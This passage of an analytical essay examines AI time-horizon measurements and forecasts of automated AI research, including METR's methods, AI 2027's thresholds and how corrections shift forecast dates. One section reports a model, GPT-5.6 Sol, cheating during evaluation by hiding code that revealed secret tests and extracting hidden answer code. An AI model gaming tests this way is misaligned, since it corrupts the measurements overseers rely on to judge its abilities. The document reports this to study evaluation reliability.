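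Some forecasts use an 80% horizon because a company can't delegate much work to an agent that fails half the time. The 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for an AI. On many two-hour tasks, a given agent either always succeeds or always fails. To find a group of tasks that the agent solves 80% of the time, METR has to look at much shorter ones, few of which are beyond the agent's abilities.

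The 80% horizon is also not a fully independent measurement. In a list of the method's limitations published by METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought and explains that the same two numbers, h and β, determine the whole fitted curve. If a new model solves more very long tasks, the curve can become flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it did no worse on short tasks.

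The current suite can't measure time horizons at higher reliability levels. The time-horizon formula implies that a 99% horizon would be 100 to 300 times shorter than the 50% one, but measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Yet the author thinks some work needs a success rate above 98% before it is worth automating, especially where mistakes are hard to detect.

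### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard agent setup. In one case, it submitted intermediate work containing hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

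METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Each treatment has a flaw. Marking a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem when it may only have found the answer. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

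Cheating also means that evaluators don't fully control the settings. METR withholds the tests, but a model that finds a way to read them gains scoring feedback. METR believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often this happens, so a few sentences in a prompt could change the measured horizon.

Depending on how METR counts the cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.9 doublings short of a one-month horizon (167 working hours), 1.2 doublings short, or already past it. A forecasting question with a threshold of 100 hours could resolve either way on the same data, so it has to specify how to treat cheating as well as the required success rate. The counting rule also affects the trend if each new model cheats more than the last. Counting those runs as failures then makes progress look slower, and counting them as successes makes it look faster.

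METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from other evidence, namely benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. This evidence suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and METR did not think the model could fully automate AI R&D.

Time-horizon estimates are imprecise even when cheating is not a major problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This estimate can't establish whether the model has reached a milestone within that range.

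### Forecasts that extend the horizon

Kwa and colleagues forecast when the 50% horizon will reach a month. The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but the discussion section ends the range in mid-2030, and the list of limitations gives the forecast as 2030. These dates assume that METR's measurement conditions continue, and the researchers say the range does not account for uncertainty about whether the results carry over to real work.

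They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. An AI that could do month-long tasks might likewise learn what it needs to know about a company. The settings weaken this argument, because METR designs its tasks to need as little background knowledge as possible. An agent could reach a one-month horizon on such tasks without showing that it can learn how an unfamiliar organisation works.

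*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) also extrapolates the trend, and puts the doubling time at roughly four months. If the trend holds, in 2027 AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, only 2.3 doublings above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable, so the extrapolation is fairly short. But a 50% horizon of two weeks on METR's tasks would not mean that a company could hand two weeks of ordinary research to an AI system.

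AI 2027's first method extrapolates the 80% time horizon to the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes and assume that it doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gives a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. The forecasters add four months for cost and speed, then subtract about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

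Errors in the task times for SWE-bench Verified also affect the 4.5-month estimate. Lifland and Jurkovic took into account a 2.5-month doubling time on that benchmark, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably too fast. Annotators had estimated that the easiest tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, but four that METR timed took its contractors an average of 33 minutes. Underestimating how long easy tasks take makes older models' horizons look too short and later improvement look too fast. Lifland and Jurkovic also used the slower trends on METR's own tasks, so the effect on their estimate is probably modest.

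Lifland's median from this method was August 2027. In May 2025 he revised it to February 2029, mostly because he had improved how the model handled diminishing returns in software research. None of the listed revisions changed the correction for affordance settings.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses the time horizon to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One of its parameters controls how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to METR's list of limitations, changing this parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

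The parameter also determines how much a correction for settings changes the forecast date. In AI 2027's version of accelerating growth, each doubling takes 90% as long as the previous one, so even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. Raising the required horizon from months to years adds several doublings, but by then each is so quick that the date hardly changes. With a constant doubling time, each added doubling delays the date by that full amount.

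In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead published the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. That is close to the 131 days METR found for models since 2023 on its revised suite. A shorter doubling time brings the milestone closer, but it doesn't make the tasks used to measure the trend more like real research.

| Forecast | Quantity extended | Settings inherited | Correction for settings |
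|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues: month-long tasks around 2030 | 50% horizon, to 167 hours | METR's conditions | None in the date |
| Anthropic: tasks of several weeks in 2027 | Task length, doubling about every four months | METR's conditions | None beyond assuming that the trend holds |
| AI 2027, Lifland: August 2027, later February 2029 | 80% horizon, to ten years | METR's conditions, including low spending | A higher required horizon, and four months for cost and speed |
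| AI 2027, Jurkovic: 2027 | 80% horizon, to 1.5 months | The same | Four months for cost and speed |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 and 2026 updates: automated coder between 2028 and 2050, depending on growth | Time horizon, with growth that can speed up or slow down | METR's conditions | Depends on the horizon the forecaster requires |

### Lifland's two thresholds

Lifland's two requirements, six months on real work and ten years on METR's tasks, describe the same ability on different scales. The six months are measured by how long the best people take when they have strong incentives to finish quickly. For the ten-year figure, Lifland assumes that METR extends its task suite and keeps hiring the same kind of people to measure task lengths.

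Six months and ten years are both working times, at 2,000 hours to a year, so they equal 1,000 and 20,000 hours. The conversion therefore multiplies the requirement by 20. That adds 4.3 doublings, which take about a year and a half at a constant 4.5 months each.

Only some of Lifland's reasons for the increase concern settings. He guesses that poor feedback is the most important difference between METR's tasks and real work, but the conversion also accounts for METR's human participants, who are not always experts in the subject and don't know the codebase when they start. A top engineer at an AI company would finish many of these tasks sooner, so a task that METR rates at ten years might take that engineer much less time.

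These human differences could account for most of the factor of 20. If a company's own engineers would be five times as fast as METR's contractors, the low end of what METR found in its own repository, a factor of four is left for feedback and everything else. If they would be 18 times as fast, almost nothing is left. Lifland notes that the advantage of knowing a codebase should shrink on long projects, which would leave more of the factor for settings. Even then, treating the whole factor as a correction for METR's generous settings would overstate the effect of those settings.

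He also considers that some of METR's scoring functions are unrealistically strict, which would be a reason to lower the requirement. His 80% intervals are wide enough to allow for this. They run from one week to 12 years for real work and from one month to 1,200 years on METR's scale. If the conversion factor is lognormal and independent of the real-work requirement, those intervals imply a factor between about 0.6 and 700. At the bottom of that range, METR's tasks would be slightly harder than real work of the same length.

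Greenblatt's factor of two or three for tasks inside AI companies suggests a smaller correction, of at most 1.6 doublings. He and Lifland may have different human workers in mind, so their estimates are not strictly comparable. But a factor of 20 is high if the workers are ordinary company staff.

Jurkovic makes no such conversion, and his median requirement is 1.5 months on METR's existing scale. He argues that METR's human participants had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reaches months. But Kwa and colleagues consider the 90 minutes artificially low, because the way they paid participants encouraged them to guess quickly or give up on tasks they might not finish.

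Nobody can currently test either threshold directly. The longest task in METR's original suite took about 30 hours, and Lifland's requirement is more than 600 times as long. Horizons that long are also ambiguous. A person on a project lasting several years would normally work with colleagues and get regular feedback from a manager, but METR's suite has no tasks with repeated human interaction. In its list of limitations, METR says there is therefore no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do such a project alone or would need the feedback a person would get.

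## What a realistic setting would be and how agents perform in one

A "realistic" setting can mean one that matches the resources of an ordinary user, the cost of the person an agent would replace, or the resources of a leading AI laboratory. The same benchmark can be generous by one standard and tight by another, so a forecaster who calls its settings unrealistic has to say which standard they are using.

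### Three meanings of "realistic"

An ordinary user pays for a standard product, has a modest budget, and usually takes the first result the agent delivers, but can answer questions and ask for changes along the way. Compared with this, the 16 scored attempts behind Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench result were generous. METR's time-horizon runs were tight compared with a setting where the agent can spend as much as the person it replaces would cost (human-cost parity), because successful runs typically cost about 3% as much as the human work.

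A leading laboratory can spend more than either standard implies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. METR assumed $150 an hour for human work on NanoGPT, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the heaviest users' agents cost several times as much as a person. The cost per task may still be no higher than a person's, since a heavy user may have agents working on many tasks at once.

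More compute doesn't always come with better feedback. Suppose a laboratory trains a large model on 512 GPUs for a week to test whether a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training) still helps at that scale. The table compares this hypothetical experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun.

| | NanoGPT speedrun | Week-long training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 512 |
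| GPU-hours in a week | 1,344 | 86,016 |
| Time to one result | 1.43 minutes | 7 days |
| Results in a week | up to about 7,000 | 1 |

The laboratory uses 64 times as much hardware and gets one result. At this scale, an agent would need more than 12 years to try 650 variants, the number GPT-5.5 tried in METR's spending experiment.

The one result is also harder to interpret. METR could retest promising NanoGPT solutions more than 40 times to rule out lucky timings, which would be far too expensive at this scale. Researchers can track the model's error during the run and stop early if it goes badly, but a change that helps on the second day may no longer help on the seventh. Small, cheap runs are only a partial substitute. In its history of the speedrun, METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion.

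A benchmark made of short training runs therefore gives agents less hardware and more feedback than they would have in such a laboratory. A forecaster who corrects only for the hardware could move the predicted date in the wrong direction.

The example also shows a weakness in human-cost parity. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the week of training costs about $172,000, while 40 hours of a researcher's time costs $6,000. The rule allows the experiment only if the human cost includes the hardware that a person would also need.

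### OpenAI's records of its researchers' requests

OpenAI's September account is the closest thing to a test with a laboratory's resources. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

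OpenAI ran an AI classifier over its researchers' sessions from January to July to see how often agents succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose over the period, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

Naam, a critic of benchmark horizons, reads OpenAI's chart as showing an unaided 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. At the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, its 80% horizon would be two to three hours, roughly ten times Naam's figure.

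The two numbers measure different things, though. METR's task lengths come from people who are new to the project, while OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, the 5- to 18-fold slowdown METR found among its contractors would turn 15 minutes into 75 minutes to four and a half hours, which could explain the whole gap.

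An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it. A researcher may step in to save time or because the plan has changed. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they may hand over harder work as agents improve, so the tasks in each group may not stay equally hard. The sessions also span seven months in which the models changed, whereas METR tests one model at a time.

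OpenAI's researchers spend so much on compute that a shortage of it probably doesn't explain the low unaided figure. The figure excludes successes that involved human help, which is an affordance setting. OpenAI's tasks are also probably harder because they depend on knowledge that METR's tasks are designed not to need. OpenAI's data don't separate these two effects. The intervention rate is the firmer result, and it shows that agents usually had a person's help when they completed half a day's work.

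### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research questions instead of single requests. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to design a detector that flags when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has seen before. An agent wrote its own paper on each question, and original authors graded the agent-written papers in the role of conference reviewers.

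The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, paid GPU time, internet access, and several AI tools for reviewing drafts. These settings are generous by an ordinary user's standard, but the model budget is less than the human work would cost. At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of work, and the original authors had spent months.

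The agents completed all of the engineering. They repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers were clear rejections, though, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

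Neither project succeeded, even with feedback. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An agent can tell at once from a RE-Bench score whether its last change helped, whereas these agents learned from the reviews that the paper was weak but had to work out for themselves what to do instead.

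This result is mostly due to the difficulty of the task. Both agents had more than half of their model budget left when they finished, and the reviewers objected to the agents' choice of data and their reasoning, not to the number of experiments. A similar setup with an older model had already built and released an iPhone app on its own, so the scaffold could support a long engineering project.

Anthropic's agents also did far better on a research problem with an automatic score. The problem was to train a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers recovered 23% in a week. Kirgis and colleagues had no such score to give their agents, and the lack of feedback is part of what makes open questions like theirs hard.

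Settings did have some effect. Trial runs with the model's reasoning turned off produced much worse papers. A software fault in OpenClaw reset the agent's session 14 times in one of the main runs and five times in the other, and the agent lost accumulated context each time. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. In this run, the budget is a more plausible cause of the weak experiments. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and began to scale up a promising solution only after most of the money was gone. Kirgis and colleagues say this partly explains the weakness, but they also consider it poor budgeting. The agent's paper had many of the same faults as the earlier ones.

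Two questions are too few to establish a success rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D. The agents fell short of a conference paper, but no person attempted the questions in six days on the same budget, so the study does not show that a researcher would have managed one under those limits.

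Agents' judgement may also be improving. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in research sessions with the choices humans made. Its best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing a good next step is easier than recognising that several days of work should be thrown away, which neither Opus agent did.

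### Requests from the middle of a project

Most of what researchers ask of agents is much smaller than producing a full paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from sessions in which researchers had used agents on their own projects. For each task, the agent received a real request from a session, a summary of the earlier instructions that still applied, and the project's files as they stood at the time of the request, including failed attempts and outdated versions. An AI grader checked the delivered work against a hidden list of about 16 yes-or-no items.

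GPT-6.1-Sol passed every item on 66.2% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 56.9%, and the other five models did so on fewer than 40%. Each model passed between 80 and 93% of the individual items on average, so most failures were partial.

For three of the weaker models, Lin and colleagues scored the same work against shorter and longer versions of the list. When the list covered only the explicit request and general professional standards, each model fully passed about 69% of tasks. When it also covered requirements from earlier instructions and the project's files, the rates fell to 40% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 32% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 28% for Kimi-K3.

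One task was to repair a broken training script. Two attempts got the training running again. One passed all 20 items, but the other passed only 16 because it had changed parts of the method that the reference paper in the project folder required. A test that checked only whether training resumed would have accepted both.

Time, compute and the number of attempts can't explain the fall from 69%, because the same work was graded both times. Adding items to the list lowers any all-or-nothing score to some extent, but these items were real requirements of the projects, so the fall reflects difficulty that a narrower test leaves out.

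Time limits probably had little effect on the overall scores either. They ranged from 30 minutes to six hours on the 67 tasks that needed no GPU, and from two to 48 hours on the other eight. Between 85 and 93% of failed runs contained something incorrect, and every model did better on completeness than on correctness. If agents had often run out of time, missing work should have been the most common fault.

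The agents did face one tight restriction, because they had to deliver their work without a reply from the researcher. In the original sessions, the researchers had sent an average of 36 messages before the request that became the task. Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items, which a researcher who noticed the problem might have fixed with a short comment. Lin and colleagues also selected only tasks of medium or high difficulty, so an agent's success rate on everyday requests could be higher.

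### The NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what people and agents have achieved when they could choose their own settings. METR reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the later records. All four agents were custom systems built by specialist teams.

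METR's researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified every record by the depth of its idea. None of the four agent records reached the two highest categories, "deep" and "breakthrough". But shallow and moderate ideas together account for a 21-fold speedup out of the total of 31-fold. The agents' contributions look much like recent ones by people. The agent Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

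The history doesn't include how much the agent teams spent, how many attempts failed, or how closely people directed the work. It also can't show whether agents hold few records because of their settings, because the task is hard, or because few teams entered an agent. METR's later spending experiment provided costs for agents working alone, but not for teams of people and agents.

### Work that people and agents do together

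Companies' figures for work that people and AI do together look much stronger than the results of tests where AI works alone. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work was at level 5, but more than 90% was at level 3 or above, which means that AI did at least large parts of it under close direction.

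Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. If the models' ratings were too high, or if people made corrections that the records don't show, 26% is an overestimate. The figure is compatible with OpenAI's intervention rate, because Claude can lead a task even if its supervisor intervenes several times.

One objection to testing agents unaided is that they can greatly speed up research when working with people, even if they can't finish it alone. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours, an agent working alone succeeds 40% of the time, and checking its work takes an hour. If the researcher redoes every failure, the task takes them an average of 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8 hours. If half an hour of guidance raises the agent's success rate to 80%, the average falls to 1.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.1 hours, making the researcher 2.6 times as fast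 as when working alone.

These numbers are invented, and estimates of the real speedup vary. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times the output with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, says calibrated answers to surveys like this are hard to get. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI substantially accelerates research before fully automating it, which is a form of the same objection.

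Other estimates start from output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. However, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic says in its August risk report that its research is significantly faster with AI but that it does not yet believe the research is twice as fast.

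Code output can grow much more than research output, because other work becomes the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster. The Next Web reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI reports that its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but its available compute has also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

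The objection therefore holds for the pace of research today, even if the speedup is closer to twofold than fourfold. How much it matters for a forecast depends on the milestone. A company with an automated coder could do without its software engineers but would still have researchers to correct the agents, so evidence from people and agents working together is relevant.

Unaided performance is the better guide to the superhuman coder milestone, which would leave engineers far less time to correct agents. With 30 agents for every research engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, the agents would finish 900 day-long tasks per engineer in one eight-hour day. If half of those tasks needed one intervention, each engineer would have to intervene about every 64 seconds.

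## How far forecast dates move when the settings change

Suppose a forecaster concludes that METR's settings make agents' time horizons five times too long for the work being forecast. Correcting for this delays the forecast date. If the trend is steady, the length of the delay depends only on that factor of five and the doubling time. If the trend is speeding up, the delay also depends on how far away the milestone is and on what drives the acceleration.

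### The delay formula

If the time horizon doubles every D months, its value after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

where H0 is today's horizon. It reaches a target T after D × log2(T/H0) months. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the same expression for the steady version of AI 2027's time-horizon model. If realistic settings divide every horizon by f, the starting point falls to H0/f and the wait becomes D × log2(f × T/H0). The difference between the two waits is

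delay = D × log2(f)

The delay doesn't depend on the target or today's horizon, so it is the same for near and distant milestones. If the settings are tight, f is below 1 and the forecast date moves earlier.

The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that METR's horizons would shrink by a factor of five if top experts set the human times. This correction applies to the human times rather than the agents' settings, but its effect on forecast dates is calculated the same way. A factor of five is 2.32 doublings, so the correction delays a milestone by about 9 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and by about 16 months if it doubles every 7.

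METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs in three ways and got horizons of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours. At 4 months per doubling, the second and third figures are about 11 and 18 months of progress ahead of the first. The table applies the formula to these and other corrections.

| Change | f | Shift at 4 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let agents spend as much as a person costs (Greenblatt's guess) | 1/3 | 6 months earlier | 11 months earlier |
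| Average the human times with an arithmetic mean | 0.8 | 1 month earlier | 2 months earlier |
| Use tasks from inside AI companies (Greenblatt's estimate) | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 months later | 7 to 11 months later |
| Have top experts set the human times | 5 | 9 months later | 16 months later |
| Count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as failures instead of discarding them | 6.3 | 11 months later | 19 months later |
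| Convert METR's tasks to real work (Lifland's thresholds) | 20 | 17 months later | 30 months later |
| Count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as failures instead of successes | 24 | 18 months later | 32 months later |

The second row comes from METR, which estimates that its task lengths would be about 25% longer if it used the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean. Because of the logarithm, even large disagreements about f have limited effects. For example, using a factor of 10 instead of 5 adds only one doubling.

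Corrections in opposite directions partly offset each other. If generous settings make the horizon five times too long and tight spending makes it three times too short, the horizon is 1.67 times too long overall. Correcting for this moves the forecast date about 3 months later at a 4-month doubling time.

### The shape of the trend

Errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the starting horizon, because they apply to every doubling before the milestone. AI 2027's time-horizon model starts in March 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. A target of 1,000 working hours is about 12 doublings away, so making each doubling a month longer delays the date by a year. A sixfold error in the starting horizon would move the date by about the same amount.

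The data do not rule out errors of that size. GPT-5 reached an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project gets a doubling time of about 7 months counting from that release and about 4 months counting from April, when it published the forecast. Over 12 doublings, the difference is three years.

The doubling time may also change along the way. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

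4.5 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) months

The next table applies this formula to Lifland's two thresholds, 1,000 working hours on real work and 20,000 on METR's tasks. The second threshold is 16.3 doublings away. The last column shows the time added by the 20-fold conversion between them. The figures don't account for AI speeding up research.

| Each doubling takes | Months to 1,000 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Cost of the 20-fold correction |
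|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 32 | 37 | 5 months |
| 8% less time | 36 | 42 | 6 months |
| The same time | 54 | 73 | 19 months |
| 10% more time | 96 | 168 | 72 months |

Switching from the steady trend to the one that speeds up by 10% makes the 20,000-hour date 36 months earlier, a shift nearly twice as large as the delay the correction adds on the steady trend. The correction adds little delay on the accelerating trend because a doubling takes only 1.3 months by the time the horizon reaches 1,000 hours. On the slowing trend, to which Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a 10% chance, the correction delays the date by six years.

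titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, criticised this accelerating curve in June 2025. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. That date does not depend on the starting horizon, so the curve would reach infinity just as soon from 15 nanoseconds as from 15 minutes.

In reply, the AI Futures Project says that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a less capable AI starts further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower.

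This answers the nanosecond example, but it complicates corrections for settings. Suppose a forecaster decides that 15 minutes on METR's tasks corresponds to only 45 seconds of real work, a 20-fold reduction. If the forecaster moves back along the curve, as the reply recommends, the horizon takes 26 months to return to 15 minutes. If the forecaster instead keeps the 4.5-month doubling time, the delay is only 5 months.

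The 26 months look too high for this purpose, because METR's data show how fast horizons are doubling now, and dividing every horizon by 20 leaves that rate unchanged. But 5 months may be too low. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration begins when AI can do projects lasting weeks to months. If the acceleration depends on the ability to do real projects of that length and has not yet begun, generous settings make its start look closer than it is. The missing 4.3 doublings then have to happen at the old pace, and the correction delays the forecast date by the full 19 months.

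The argument that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially also depends partly on settings. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth can never reach. Its definition of the horizon allows an AI more working time and compute on longer tasks, in proportion to what people use. METR's paper has no such speed or compute requirement, but the project considers its own requirements roughly consistent with METR's data so far.

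Lifland imagines human programmers running 100 times faster, so that they could make 100 attempts in the time a person normally needs for one. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. This is best-of-k with k = 100, and Lifland notes that the programmers must be able to tell when they have succeeded. On a vague project without tests, they might not know which attempt to keep. The thought experiment therefore gives less support for infinite horizons on the kind of work that METR's tasks leave out.

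### Distortions that change between models

The delay formula assumes that settings inflate every model's horizon by the same factor. If a new model comes out every four months with twice the measured horizon of the last, but the inflation factor grows by 10% each time, the true horizon grows only 1.82-fold per model. It then doubles every 4.6 months instead of every 4.

Over ten doublings this delays a milestone by about six months, whereas a constant 10% inflation would delay it by about two weeks. If the inflation shrank at the same rate, the milestone would arrive about five months earlier. More generally, if the inflation takes E months to double, the true doubling time follows from

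1/D_true = 1/D − 1/E

The evidence on whether the inflation is changing is indirect. In METR's data, the cost of successful runs did not trend upward as a share of human cost, which is the strongest evidence against a large change. Success rates also rose about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones up to May 2025.

Two tentative findings suggest the inflation may be growing. Maintainers' approval of AI-written code rose more slowly than automatic test scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated unusually often, which inflates horizons if evaluators count cheating runs as successes.

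The gap between scores on tasks that a program can grade and performance on other work could also plausibly grow if developers put more and more effort into training on gradable tasks. METR points out that developers already train models extensively on such tasks. A benchmark would therefore overstate real-world ability unless its tasks were more realistic than the ones developers use for training.

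Best-of-k, on the other hand, may be inflating scores less over time, since repeated runs helped newer models less in AISI's experiments.

Errors in estimated task length can also change the measured trend. METR argues that they should matter little over the whole history, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. But METR researcher Tom Cunningham notes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, so a consistent error in estimating them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published its paper, doubling every 3.5 months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates and the estimates for short tasks are right, horizons grew threefold, doubling every 5.7 months.

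The 50% and 80% horizons have stopped rising together, which may be another sign that the distortion is changing. *METR Time Horizons* describes the faster trend since 2024 and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. A commenter observes that 80% horizons had already returned to roughly their earlier slope after o3, while 50% horizons kept rising quickly. According to the discussion, measurement noise may have raised recent 50% figures.

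The fitting method could also explain the divergence, since success on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. But if the divergence is real, forecasts that start from 50% horizons will increasingly overstate how much work a company can reliably delegate. AI 2027 avoids this problem by using the 80% horizon.

### When generous settings cancel out

A defender of these forecasts could reply that generous settings don't distort the date if the milestone is on the same scale as the measurements. If METR's tasks make every horizon 20 times too long, a forecaster can also make the target 20 times longer and still get the right date.

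The reply holds fully for predictions about the benchmark itself. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that METR's 80% horizon had advanced 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Both the prediction and the result were on METR's scale, so a constant inflation could not affect the comparison, though the project did have to adjust for METR's revised task suite. The reply also holds for Kwa and colleagues' forecast of month-long tasks around 2030 if that forecast refers only to tasks like METR's.

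If a milestone is instead defined by real work, as a superhuman coder is, a forecaster has to estimate how many hours on METR's tasks correspond to the required ability, which means estimating f. The uncertainty is then in the target rather than the starting horizon. Lifland's intervals imply a factor between about 0.6 and 700. On a steady trend, applying those values would put the date anywhere from 3 months earlier to 43 months later than using no conversion.

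Jurkovic sets his threshold of 1.5 months on METR's scale without a separate conversion, so the inflation cancels only if the threshold already allows for it. If he based the threshold on how long real coding projects last, it leaves the inflation out. His interval of 16 to 4,000 hours is wide enough to cover much of the inflation, but his median date would still be too early.

The factor also has to be right for tasks as long as those in the milestone, and it may be different for those tasks than for today's. Greenblatt puts it at two or three for current work inside AI companies, while Lifland's conversion implies 20 for projects lasting many months. Both could be right if poor feedback and unclear goals matter more on longer projects. A forecaster who applied today's factor of 2.5 to a milestone where the true factor is 20 would leave out three doublings, which take 13.5 months on AI 2027's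 steady trend.

RE-Bench's scoring feedback raises the same problem. A forecast of real work can ignore the feedback's effect only if removing it would hurt people's and agents' performance equally, and it would probably hurt agents more.

### Counting a correction twice

Forecasters who make several corrections risk the opposite error of counting the same effect twice, which is easy to do with best-of-k. Jurkovic guesses that best-of-k is worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench, and his feedback gap starts from that figure. If a forecaster required agents to saturate RE-Bench in a single attempt, the saturation date would move later by about that much. Leaving the feedback gap unchanged would then count the loss of best-of-k twice.

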